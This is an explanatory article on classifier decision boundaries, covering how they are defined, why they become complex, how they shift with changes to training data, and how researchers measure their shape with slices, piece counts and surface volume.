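# Decision boundaries learned by classifiers: why they can be hard to interpret and sensitive to small changes in the training data

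## What is a decision boundary, and what can make it change?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a loan application to "approve" or "refuse". Each input is described by a list of numbers, called features, which for a loan might be income, existing debt and years in the current job. Every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with a single predicted class, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions of different classes meet.

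A learning algorithm works out the boundary from a training set, a collection of past examples labeled with their classes. The boundary may be too intricate for anyone to describe, and it may move when somebody adds, removes or relabels a few examples. Either problem can occur without the other, since a straight boundary can move a long way after one example changes, while an intricate boundary can stay where it is.

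The second problem matters most when the prediction is about a person. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) imagine somebody in reasonable financial health whose car loan is approved or refused depending on whether an unrelated person once applied to the same bank and so ended up in the training data. They also found that single records do change the predictions of trained networks. In the US, a lender that refuses credit has to state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official interpretation of that duty, which says that the reasons given for credit scoring systems must "relate only to those factors actually scored". A stranger's presence in the training set is not a scored factor, so the lender could comply by listing high debt and a short work history, without the applicant learning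 that the outcome depended on someone else's application.

### Scores, regions and margins

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i at input x. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score:

D = { x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) = max_k f_k(x) for some i ≠ j }

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define a decision boundary this way, and *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) applies the same definition to large language models. A language model acts as a classifier when, for instance, it gives one probability to the answer "spam" and another to "not spam".

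An input is on a decision boundary only if classes tie for the highest score. If three classes score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the first two tie, but the input is inside the third class's region, not on a boundary. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) explicitly excludes such ties.

A decision region is a connected set of inputs that all receive the same predicted class. One class can consist of several separate regions, as *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) points out. Some classifiers have scores that jump without passing through a tie. Their boundary is where the jump occurs, and any neighbourhood of a point on it, however small, contains inputs with different predicted classes.

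A classifier's decision boundaries, together with which class lies on each side, determine its predicted classes but not its scores. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) write in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that one can describe a network classifier entirely by its boundaries, but this holds only for the predicted classes. Panahi and colleagues note that two classifiers can have the same boundary and still transform nearby inputs very differently before assigning a label.

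The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary, which is also the length of the smallest change that would move it there. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also covers other uses of the word, for the difference between class scores and for distances measured inside a network's hidden layers. Here "margin" always means distance in the input space. The exact margin is generally too hard to compute for a deep network, so Mickisch and colleagues look for a small change to the input that changes the prediction. The length of that change is an upper bound on the margin, since the boundary must be at least that close.

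### Five types of classifier

A linear classifier, one of the older types, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative (Faouzi and Colliot, 2023, *Classic machine learning methods*). Its boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions, when there are more.

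A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest training example, or the majority label among the closest k. With k = 1, the boundary runs halfway between neighbouring examples of different classes.

A decision tree is a flow chart of tests that each compare one feature with a threshold ("debt above 20,000?"). At each step, the algorithm picks the feature and threshold that split the training examples into two groups as pure in class as possible, then repeats this within each group. The resulting regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Unless it is stopped earlier, the tree can grow until every final box holds training examples of only one class.

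When a hyperplane can separate two classes, infinitely many hyperplanes can. The support vector machine picks the one whose distance to the closest training examples is largest. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples at the edge of the gap between the classes, inside it, or on the wrong side. Deleting any other example leaves the boundary unchanged. A kernel, which is a function that compares pairs of inputs, lets the same method produce curved boundaries.

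A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the network behaves like a linear function, so its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps meant to lower a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the labels badly.

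These types differ in capacity, the range of boundaries each can represent. A linear classifier can produce only flat boundaries, while a deep tree or a large network can produce boundaries of many different shapes.

### The best possible boundary

Features rarely determine the class completely. For example, two loan applicants with identical features may differ in whether they repay. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the true probability that an input x belongs to class 1. Predicting class 1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting class 0 is wrong with probability η(x), so the better choice is class 1 when η(x) is at least 1/2 and class 0 otherwise. Because this rule minimizes the probability of error at every input, no other rule based on the same features can have a lower overall error rate. It is called the Bayes classifier, and its decision boundary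 is the set of inputs where η(x) = 1/2.

Chen and Shah (2018) also show, in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, that when a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier at an input x, its probability of error there is higher by exactly |2η(x) − 1|. The increase is 0.8 where η = 0.9, but only 0.04 where η = 0.52. A learned boundary can therefore be far from the Bayes boundary in areas where the classes are almost evenly mixed and lose hardly any accuracy. Two such boundaries can have about the same test accuracy and still classify particular people differently.

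In practice η is unknown, so the algorithm has to learn a boundary from the training set. A model underfits when its boundary is too simple to follow the real pattern. It overfits when its boundary follows accidents of the particular training set and so does worse on new inputs. These accidents often come from label noise, meaning wrong class labels in the training data. Similar accidents occur even when every label is recorded correctly, because where η = 0.9, one example in ten on average belongs to the less likely class.

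Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including mislabelled ones. A model that interpolates may or may not overfit, because overfitting depends on how the model performs on inputs outside the training set.

### Ten points on a line

A training set has one feature x and ten examples, at x = 1, 2, …, 10. Those from 1 to 5 have class 0 and those from 6 to 10 have class 1. We can compare two learners on this data. One is nearest neighbour with k = 1. The other predicts class 0 below a threshold and class 1 above it, choosing the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If all thresholds in the gap between two examples do equally well, it takes the middle of the gap.

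Nearest neighbour switches class at 5.5, halfway between 5 and 6. Any threshold between 5 and 6 makes no mistakes, and the middle of that gap is also 5.5, so the two learners agree on every input.

Now relabel the example at 3 as class 1.

| Learner | Boundary before | Boundary after | Training mistakes after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 5.5 | 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5 | 0 |
| Best single threshold | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

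Nearest neighbour interpolates, so it creates an island of class 1 around the relabelled example, extending halfway to the neighbour on each side. The threshold learner cannot represent an island. It keeps the same boundary and misclassifies one example, because every other threshold would misclassify at least two. Boundary complexity, the intricacy of a boundary, can be measured by counting boundary points. By this measure, it rises from one to three for nearest neighbour and stays at one for the threshold learner.

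We can't tell from the ten examples which learner is right. Nearest neighbour has overfitted if the new label is a clerical error, but the threshold underfits if class 1 really does have a pocket around 3. Nearest neighbour with k = 3 would match the threshold here, because the two class 0 neighbours outvote the odd example, and its boundary also stays at 5.5.

The threshold's steadiness depends partly on the choice of example, though. Relabeling the point at 5 instead of the point at 3 moves both learners' boundaries to 4.5. If only the point at 4 is relabeled, thresholds of 3.5 and 5.5 each make one mistake, so the threshold learner needs an arbitrary rule to choose between them.

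Google PAIR's interactive article *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* gives a two-dimensional example of how changing one training point can change a boundary. It shows two simple models whose training sets differ only in the colour of one isolated dot. Their boundary lines are very different near that dot.

### Three ways for a prediction to change

Input sensitivity is how easily a fixed classifier's prediction changes when the input is slightly altered. For example, a bank's model might change its prediction for an applicant if their reported income rose by one per cent. The margin measures this sensitivity directly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to get a different prediction.

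Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure. It trains the model on inputs altered to make the current model err. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: (1/m) Σ_i max { loss(f_θ(x′), y_i) : ‖x′ − x_i‖ ≤ γ }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, m is the number of training examples, and x_i and y_i are the i-th example and its label. For each example, the inner step searches within a radius γ for the altered version x′ on which the current network has the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered versions. The two steps alternate, and in practice the search is approximate. This training is meant to keep the boundary at least γ away from every training example.

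The formula uses the labels as given. If the example at 3 is relabelled as class 1 and γ = 0.4, the formula requires class 1 everywhere from 2.6 to 3.4, even if the label is a mistake. Adversarial training aims to reduce sensitivity to changes in the input, and its definition does not guarantee that the boundary will stay the same when the training data changes.

Training-data sensitivity is how much the learned boundary or its predictions change when a few training examples are added, removed, moved or relabelled. For example, an applicant's file might stay the same while a stranger's record is removed from the training set. A stability result is a formal guarantee that a small change of this kind causes only a small change in some stated output of the learner. A related statistical quantity is variance, which Chen and Shah describe as how much an estimate changes with the training data.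 Variance averages over entire new training sets, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of one record.

An input with a large margin can still change class when a training point is relabelled. Before the relabelling, the input x = 3 had a margin of 2.5 under nearest neighbour, so it would have had to move a quarter of the line's length to change class. The single new label changed its class without moving it. The input x = 5.4 has a margin of only 0.1, yet its prediction is the same before and after the relabelling.

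Run-to-run variation is the difference between models trained on the same data. Neural networks start from random weights and usually process their examples in random order, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. The bank could retrain on the same file with only a different random seed and refuse somebody it would otherwise have approved. The two learners in the ten-point example don't vary in this way, as long as they break ties by a fixed rule.

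This makes training-data sensitivity hard to measure in networks. If a researcher deletes one record and retrains the network, any changed prediction might come from the deletion or from the new run. Black and Fredrikson hold the starting weights and the behaviour of the graphics processors fixed while they vary the data. The alternative is to train many models with the record and many without it, then compare averages. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating one record's effect with a standard deviation of σ takes a number of training runs that grows at least as fast as 1/σ², so halving the standard deviation takes roughly four times as many runs.

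## Why do classifiers learn complicated boundaries?

Sometimes the true boundary between the classes is complicated, so an accurate classifier has to learn a complicated boundary. Parity is an extreme case. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, and its class depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Changing the digit in any one of those positions changes the class, so every input has neighbours of the other class. With two or more such positions, no flat boundary can separate the classes.

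Real data is rarely that bad, but tables of records come closer than photographs do. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that a small change in a table entry, such as the day of the week, can come with an abrupt change in the outcome, whereas similar images usually have the same label. They trained networks on 16 tabular classification datasets and measured how much each network's scores rose and fell along straight paths between training examples. The most accurate networks had fairly smooth scores on some datasets, but on others their scores rose and fell a lot, so smoother networks were missing part of the real pattern.

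The same network design can also learn a simple or a complicated function, depending on the task. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (*SplineCam*, 2023) made a simple outline and a complicated one from the same picture, then trained an identical network on each to compute the distance from any point to the outline. The network trained on the complicated outline divided the plane into many more regions where its output was linear.

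### The shapes a model can make

A boundary may also be complicated because the model can't represent the right shape directly. Suppose a bank should refuse anyone whose debt exceeds half their income. On a chart of debt against income, the boundary is a slanted line, which a linear classifier can represent exactly. A decision tree divides the chart into boxes, so it has to approximate the line with a staircase, and a closer approximation takes more steps. If the bank should instead refuse people with debt above 20,000 and income below 30,000, the tree needs only two cuts, but no single straight line can represent the rule.

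Researchers can measure the capacity of a ReLU network by counting its linear pieces, the regions within which the network behaves like one linear function. Humayun and colleagues prove that the boundary of a two-class network has at most one flat segment in each linear piece, so the boundary can't have more flat segments than the network has linear pieces.

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, meaning a layer between the inputs and the output, of n units. Each unit switches between zero and a positive value along a line in the plane. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines. Those crossings cut it into at most k parts, and each part splits an existing region in two. Starting from one region, the largest possible number of pieces is

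1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

which is 56 for n = 10.

Adding layers raises the maximum number of linear regions much faster than adding units to one layer. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains why by comparing a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. With two inputs and ten units in the first layer, five units can work on each input. Alternately adding and subtracting their outputs gives a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as the input goes from 1 to 2, and so on up to 5. Doing this for both inputs folds the 25 unit squares of a five-by-five grid on top of one another. Points that land together give the second layer the same values, so any pattern it produces appears in all 25 squares, just as one cut through folded paper makes many holes.

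A second layer of ten units can draw 56 pieces, so the two layers together can make at least 25 × 56 = 1,400. For n_0 inputs and L layers with n_1, …, n_L units, each layer having at least n_0 units, the general result is

maximum number of pieces ≥ (⌊n_1/n_0⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n_0⌋)^{n_0} × Σ_{j=0}^{n_0} C(n_L, j)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and C(n_L, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n_L. The table applies both formulas to networks with two inputs.

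| Total units | Maximum with one layer | Maximum with layers of ten is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 56 | 56 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,400 |
| 30 | 466 | 35,000 |
| 40 | 821 | 875,000 |

Montúfar and colleagues also trained two networks with 20 units each on a two-dimensional problem. The network with two layers of ten units followed the desired boundary more closely than the one with a single layer, and its boundary had more pieces.

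### Fitting every label

A high-capacity model can learn a simple boundary, but fitting every training label exactly often requires a complicated one. In the ten-point example, relabelling one point was enough to create an island in the nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary. Any other classifier that fits a wrong label surrounded by correct ones must also have a boundary somewhere between them.

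Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved a formal version of this in *How benign is benign overfitting?*. Suppose that most of the data lies in a limited number of small balls of radius ρ, each containing inputs of only one true class, and that each training label is wrong with probability η. With enough training examples, every ball probably contains at least one mislabeled example. A classifier that fits all the training labels then predicts the wrong class somewhere in every ball. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so every input in the balls is within 2ρ of an input that the classifier gets wrong.

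The amount of noise can be modest. If 100 equally likely balls together contain all the data and η is 5%, then by the theorem (100/0.05) × ln(100/0.01), or about 18,400, training examples are enough to give a 99% chance that every ball contains a flipped label. That is about 184 examples per ball, of which about nine on average have flipped labels.

The theorem holds even if the wrongly classified regions are small. In principle, a classifier could be right everywhere except at the flipped examples, with almost no loss of ordinary test accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues found something close to this in an experiment. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was slight, the copies were too alike for the network to fit the flipped labels, and it stayed accurate even on adversarially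 altered inputs. With more noise, the network fitted every label. Over a range of flip rates, it still made almost no mistakes on ordinary test inputs, but its error on adversarially altered ones rose sharply.

Adversarial training discourages these islands because it requires a margin around each training example. In another experiment, the same researchers gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. This is good evidence that adversarial training leaves out noisy labels before clean ones. However, the network must still have fitted most of the noisy labels, since roughly 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images had random labels.

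Correctly labelled but unusual examples can bend the boundary in the same way, since a learner often can't distinguish them from mistakes. Their influence is probably greatest where there is little other data. Schneider (2023) argues in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors* that boundaries tend to run through the sparse areas between clusters, where a few examples largely determine their exact position. Schneider averaged image classifiers' output for each image with their outputs for its three nearest training examples. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this changed about 1% of predictions, and the affected images tended to be further than average from their neighbours. The result fits Schneider's account but is only indirect evidence, because the test didn't delete those few examples and retrain the classifiers.

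### What the training loss leaves out

The usual training loss has no term that penalizes the number of pieces or bends in the boundary. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. It falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even after an example is on the correct side of the boundary.

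The loss also depends only on the scores at the training examples. Two networks with identical scores there have equal losses, even if one has a straight boundary between the examples and the other a winding one. The loss alone therefore does not favor the straight boundary.

Practitioners do use regularization, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) argues that these methods act on the score function rather than the boundary. If a two-class network predicts one class when its score is positive and the other when it is negative, multiplying the score by 0.001 makes the function much smaller by most measures but leaves the boundary unchanged. Such regularization may still affect the boundary by changing the course of training, but it doesn't guarantee a simple one.

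### Far fewer pieces than the maximum

A trained deep network, however, has far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) first shows that the largest counts are fragile. In a known construction, 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth, so 34 units are enough for 1,024 teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights, most of the pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that a sufficiently small change in the weights never removes a piece, so highly complex networks are not confined to isolated settings of the weights. The two results are compatible, because a sufficiently small change may be much smaller than the noise that was added.

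For networks with random starting weights, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of pieces along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, rather than growing exponentially with depth. A unit adds a piece each time its weighted sum crosses the level at which the unit switches on. To add many pieces along a short line, the sum would have to swing steeply up and down, or the switching level would have to fall within the narrow range of some small fluctuations in the sum. Random weights rarely produce either arrangement, and gradient-based training also seems to have difficulty producing them. In networks trained on MNIST, the number of pieces along a line started close to the number of units, dipped early in training and then recovered, never moving far from its starting value.

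In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) extend their count of pieces to whole planes. They predict about N²/2 pieces for a network with N units and two inputs, whatever its depth. A network with three layers of 32 units would therefore have about 4,608. By the formula of Montúfar and colleagues, the same network could have at least 34.7 million, while a single layer of 96 units could have at most 4,657. By this measure, the typical deep network is about as complex as a shallow one with the same number of units.

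They then tried to increase the number of pieces by training this network to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, a task where more pieces should help. The count rose, but only to a small multiple of its starting value. To the extent that the network fit the labels, it must therefore have done so mostly by rearranging its existing pieces.

These experiments used small networks, and the theorems don't guarantee that the counts stay low during training. The counts are also low only relative to the maximum. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even one layer of 96 units has more inputs than units, and such a layer typically divides the input space into 2^96 pieces, or about 8 × 10^28. A network may therefore have a modest number of pieces on any particular line or plane but far too many in total to list. Researchers have to measure separately how many of these pieces the decision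 boundary crosses.

### Simple patterns first

How training proceeds also affects which boundary a network learns. Networks tend to learn the slow variations in a function before the rapid ones, which is known as spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 by training a network on a sum of ten sine waves. The network fitted the slower waves first, even though the waves differed in size by up to a factor of ten (*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications*, 2026). Researchers have since seen this pattern in many architectures and datasets, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), and the rapid variations often remain poorly fitted after the loss has levelled off.

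This means a classifier learns the most intricate parts of its boundary later. Scores generally have to vary rapidly to produce many bends close together or an island around one wrong label. That may be why, in the experiment with the 0 and the 1, Sanyal and colleagues' network had fitted the correct labels by the 20th training iteration but the flipped ones only by the 160th.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that deep networks first learn the main directions of variation in the dataset. These often happen to correspond to slow waves, so slowness itself may not determine what networks learn first. In an artificial dataset built around a different frequency, networks learn waves near that frequency before slower ones.

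Spectral bias is one form of simplicity bias, the general tendency of networks to fit their data with simple functions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers define "simple" in several ways that are not equivalent. Two older results, both reviewed in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), concern boundaries fairly directly. Kalimeris and colleagues found that early in training, a linear classifier can account for most of a highly nonlinear network's predictions. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data whose classes could be separated by either of two features, one needing a single threshold and the other several. The networks relied on the single-threshold feature even when it left a smaller margin.

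Researchers have recently disagreed about where the bias comes from. Teney and colleagues attribute it mainly to the activation function (the operation each unit applies to its weighted sum), and to ReLU in particular. Their method learns a new activation function for each dataset. The learned functions hardly improved on ReLU for image classification. On the tabular datasets, where ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, the learned functions closed the gap, and the best variant had sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, like those of a tree. But *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* says that ReLU weakens spectral bias, because each unit can put a kink in the function. The two claims may differ partly because they use different measures of simplicity.

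The algorithm that updates the weights also affects which patterns a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a fast new algorithm used by the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. It shows that in a simplified linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and then adds weaker ones one at a time, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. The paper also reports an experiment with image classifiers trained on MNIST digits, each with an added bright pixel whose position revealed the label. The classifier trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Both had the same network design and training data, so architecture alone can't determine what a network learns first.

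Which algorithm did better depended on the data. When the researchers made the extra pixel brighter, it became the strongest pattern. Gradient descent then produced a classifier that relied on the pixel, and Muon gave better accuracy on digits without it.

Simplicity bias doesn't stop a network from eventually learning a complicated boundary. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with a trade-off. They suppose that learning picks the rule p with the lowest total cost:

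total cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule's predictions differ from the true probabilities. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.20 extra bits per example, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05. The simple rule needs fewer bits in total below 6,000 examples, and the complex rule needs fewer above that. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, networks switched from simple features to complex ones as the training set grew, in the order the theory predicts.

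The bias can be too strong for the task. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work in which researchers constructed noisy datasets that transformers, the type of network behind large language models, failed to learn from because the bias was too strong.

There is now good evidence from many kinds of network that standard training tends to fit simple patterns first, but the final boundary can still be complex. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, networks became steadily more complex as training went on. A network trained until it fits every wrong label must include the islands around those mislabeled points.

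### When the simpler boundary is worse

A simple boundary can pass too close to the data, which makes the classifier easier to fool. Sanyal and colleagues show this with clusters of points on a grid. In a simplified version of their example, class 0 has points at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on in both directions, and class 1 has points at (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. The line y = x + 1/2 separates the classes and is about 0.35 from every point. No other straight line that separates them stays further from its closest point. A staircase with many segments, running halfway between neighbouring points of different classes, is 0.5 from every point, so an attacker would have to move a point about 41% further to cross it.

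Their theorem guarantees only a small benefit. In their construction, any straight line that fits the data is wrong on at least 0.05% of inputs under attack, while a rule based on the nearest grid point makes no errors. So the theorem shows that a simple boundary can be less robust than necessary, but gives little indication of how much this matters in practice.

The grid rule looks more complicated than a straight line, but grid rules are less complex by a standard statistical measure, the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number of points for which a family of classifiers can produce every possible labelling, and it is one lower for grid rules than for straight lines. A boundary that looks intricate may therefore come from a family that can produce relatively few labellings, in which case it needn't take more data to learn than a simple-looking one.

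Sanyal and colleagues claim that this problem occurs in real training. On a two-dimensional dataset of coloured blobs, ReLU networks learned simpler boundaries than nearest neighbour did, and these passed closer to the data. They also tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with detailed labels grouped into broader classes. They trained one network on the broad classes and another on the detailed labels, then added up the second network's scores within each broad class. The second network made fewer errors at every attack strength they tried. This fits their view that standard training separates the classes too crudely, but they didn't measure the complexity of either network's boundary.

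In a two-dimensional problem with 300 training examples per class, however, Piwek and colleagues found that adversarial training produced a simpler and more robust boundary than ordinary training. The boundary from ordinary training had 491 flat pieces and 99.65% test accuracy, while the one from adversarial training had 254 pieces and 100% test accuracy.

The results are compatible because the classes are arranged differently in the two problems. In the second problem, ordinary training had added unneeded bends, and removing them left more room between the boundary and the examples. In the blob problem, the boundary had too few bends to stay clear of the blobs. Counting pieces also gives a tiny kink the same weight as a long side of a staircase. Deciding whether a boundary is too complicated requires knowing how the classes are arranged as well as how many pieces the boundary has.

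## How complicated are learned boundaries when they are measured?

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels). The decision boundary of a classifier for these images is a surface with 3,071 dimensions. Nobody can map it by testing inputs on a grid, because a grid with 100 steps per feature needs 10,000 points for two features but 10^6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Researchers instead look at the boundary in two dimensions or measure some property of it at a sample of points.

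### Projections and slices

A projection flattens the inputs onto a plane. Paiton and colleagues point out that different inputs can land on the same spot, the distances between them change, and a viewer can't work back from a spot to a particular input. Suppose there are three features and the class depends only on whether the third is above 2. If the projection drops that feature, the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) land on the same spot even though their classes differ. The classes look mixed, although the boundary between them is flat.

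A slice shows the inputs on one plane through the input space, coloured by predicted class. The classes and distances on the plane are correct, but the slice omits everything off the plane. Two patches of one class may therefore belong to a single region, just as a cut through a doughnut can show two separate discs.

Slices also tend to make the boundary look too far away, because the shortest path to it almost always leaves the slice. If the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image were flat, a randomly oriented two-dimensional slice through the image would typically show it at around 40 times its true distance. The distance on the slice is the true distance divided by the length of a projection onto the slice, where the projected vector has length 1 and points straight at the boundary. With n features, the projection's squared length averages 2/n.

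For ReLU networks, Humayun and colleagues compute slices exactly. Their program, SplineCam, starts with a polygon on the chosen plane and draws the line along which each first-layer unit switches on. These lines cut the polygon into smaller ones. The first layer is linear within each smaller polygon, so the second layer's switching lines are also straight there, and the program can repeat the step for every layer. Finally, it adds the decision boundary. SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 polygons for a network with 138 million weights.

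They also compared two network designs on the same slice through the space of MNIST digits. In a fully connected network, each unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, while a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image. The fully connected network had 318 linear pieces, and the convolutional network had 8,814 even though it had fewer weights. The decision boundary may cross only some of these pieces.

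A slice can miss the boundary completely. Humayun and colleagues followed a network as it learned to tell Egyptian cats from tabbies, using two slices through images of the cats. The boundary hardly changed between the 50th and 100th passes through the training data, then shifted suddenly before the 150th and no longer appeared in one of the slices.

### Counting the flat pieces

Piwek and colleagues count every flat piece of a ReLU network's boundary, including those that a slice would miss. They write a two-class network's score as the difference between two functions, each the maximum of a list of linear functions. The boundary is where the two maxima are equal.

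A classifier with one feature and the score max(−x, x) − 1 has a boundary made up of two points, x = −1 and x = 1. The counting method turns each linear function ax + b into the point (a, b). The first list gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the second, which contains only the constant 1, gives (0, 1). A string laid over the top of these three points rises from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and falls to (1, 0). Each stretch of string that joins a point from one list to a point from the other corresponds to one piece of the boundary, so the count is two. With more features, the same rule applies to a surface instead of a string.

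The calculation becomes impractical as the numbers of features and layers grow, so Piwek and colleagues used two features and two hidden layers. In one problem the data formed a three-by-three grid of clusters, and in the other they formed a spiral. The counts of 491 and 254 pieces given earlier come from the spiral. They compared ordinary training, training with random noise added to the inputs, and adversarial training. The table gives averages over ten runs.

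| | Ordinary training | With random noise | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary pieces, clusters | 43 | 41 | 36 |
| Boundary pieces, spiral | 377 | 272 | 259 |
| Test accuracy, spiral | 93.60% | 99.15% | 99.35% |

The three cluster networks they pictured had 46, 41 and 40 pieces. Those networks alone would be weak evidence, since the count under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.3 between runs. Even the difference between the averages of 43 and 41 could easily be chance. The average of 36 for adversarial training is harder to explain by chance, and both reductions on the spiral are far larger than the variation between runs. However, ordinary training sometimes missed the shape of the spiral, so the comparison there is partly between good and bad fits.

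The same experiments also measured how many linear pieces the boundary crosses, which the total number of pieces does not show. Before training, a spiral network had 2,432 linear pieces on average, and its boundary crossed about 90 of them. After ordinary training it had 1,915, and the boundary crossed 377. By this measure, the boundary became about four times as complicated even though the network as a whole became simpler.

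Both counts typically rose, fell and levelled off during training, but the boundary count peaked later and took longer to settle.

### Measuring the surface

A piece count does not reflect the size of the pieces. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, by Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), measures how much surface the boundary has. With two features this is the length of a line, with three it is an area, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent, which they call volume. A winding boundary has more surface than a straight one.

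They scatter random points over part of the input space and count how many are within a small distance ε of the boundary. In a square with sides of one metre, a straight boundary from side to side has a strip one centimetre wide on each side of it, so about 2% of random points fall within one centimetre. If the boundary is twice as long, the figure is about 4%. In general,

share of points within ε ≈ 2ε × S / V

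where S is the surface volume of the boundary and V is the volume of the area sampled. The approximation requires ε to be small compared with the bends in the boundary. For a given precision, the number of random points needed does not grow with the number of features, which is why the method works for images. Burfitt and colleagues used 100,000 points for each measurement.

One way to test whether a point is within ε of the boundary is to change every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, then check whether the prediction changes. This one-step adversarial attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the measured share of points within ε of the boundary is a lower bound. The test is least reliable far from the data, where small changes to the input may hardly affect the loss.

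They therefore concentrated on small cubes around the training images and on areas near the boundary. To find these areas, they drew straight lines between training images of different classes, located a point where each line crosses the boundary, and sampled around these points.

The experiments used small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Ten networks were trained at each of several rates of dropout, a regularization method that switches off random units at each training step. In convolutional networks, the surface volume around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, the volume was smallest at a rate of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off from about 0.3.

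Between the classes, however, the surface volume of convolutional networks generally rose with dropout. The most accurate networks thus had relatively little boundary near the training images, but often more between classes. The abstract's description of boundary volume in convolutional networks as "inversely proportional to classification accuracy" is therefore too broad, because it fits only the area near the training images. The researchers also trained these networks for longer at higher dropout rates, so dropout may not be the only cause.

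Results for fully connected networks were mixed. On MNIST, as dropout increased, the volume between classes fell under one training algorithm and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was highest where the volume between classes was largest. Burfitt and colleagues take these results as a sign that accuracy is best at a turning point in one of the two volumes. But each experiment has two noisy curves, and either a peak or a trough counts as a turning point, so a match would often occur by chance. The results are therefore weak evidence of a general connection.

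### Distance and curvature

Paiton and colleagues examined the boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and continued until they had 50 directions. Because this kind of search can miss smaller changes, the lengths of the changes they found are upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary.

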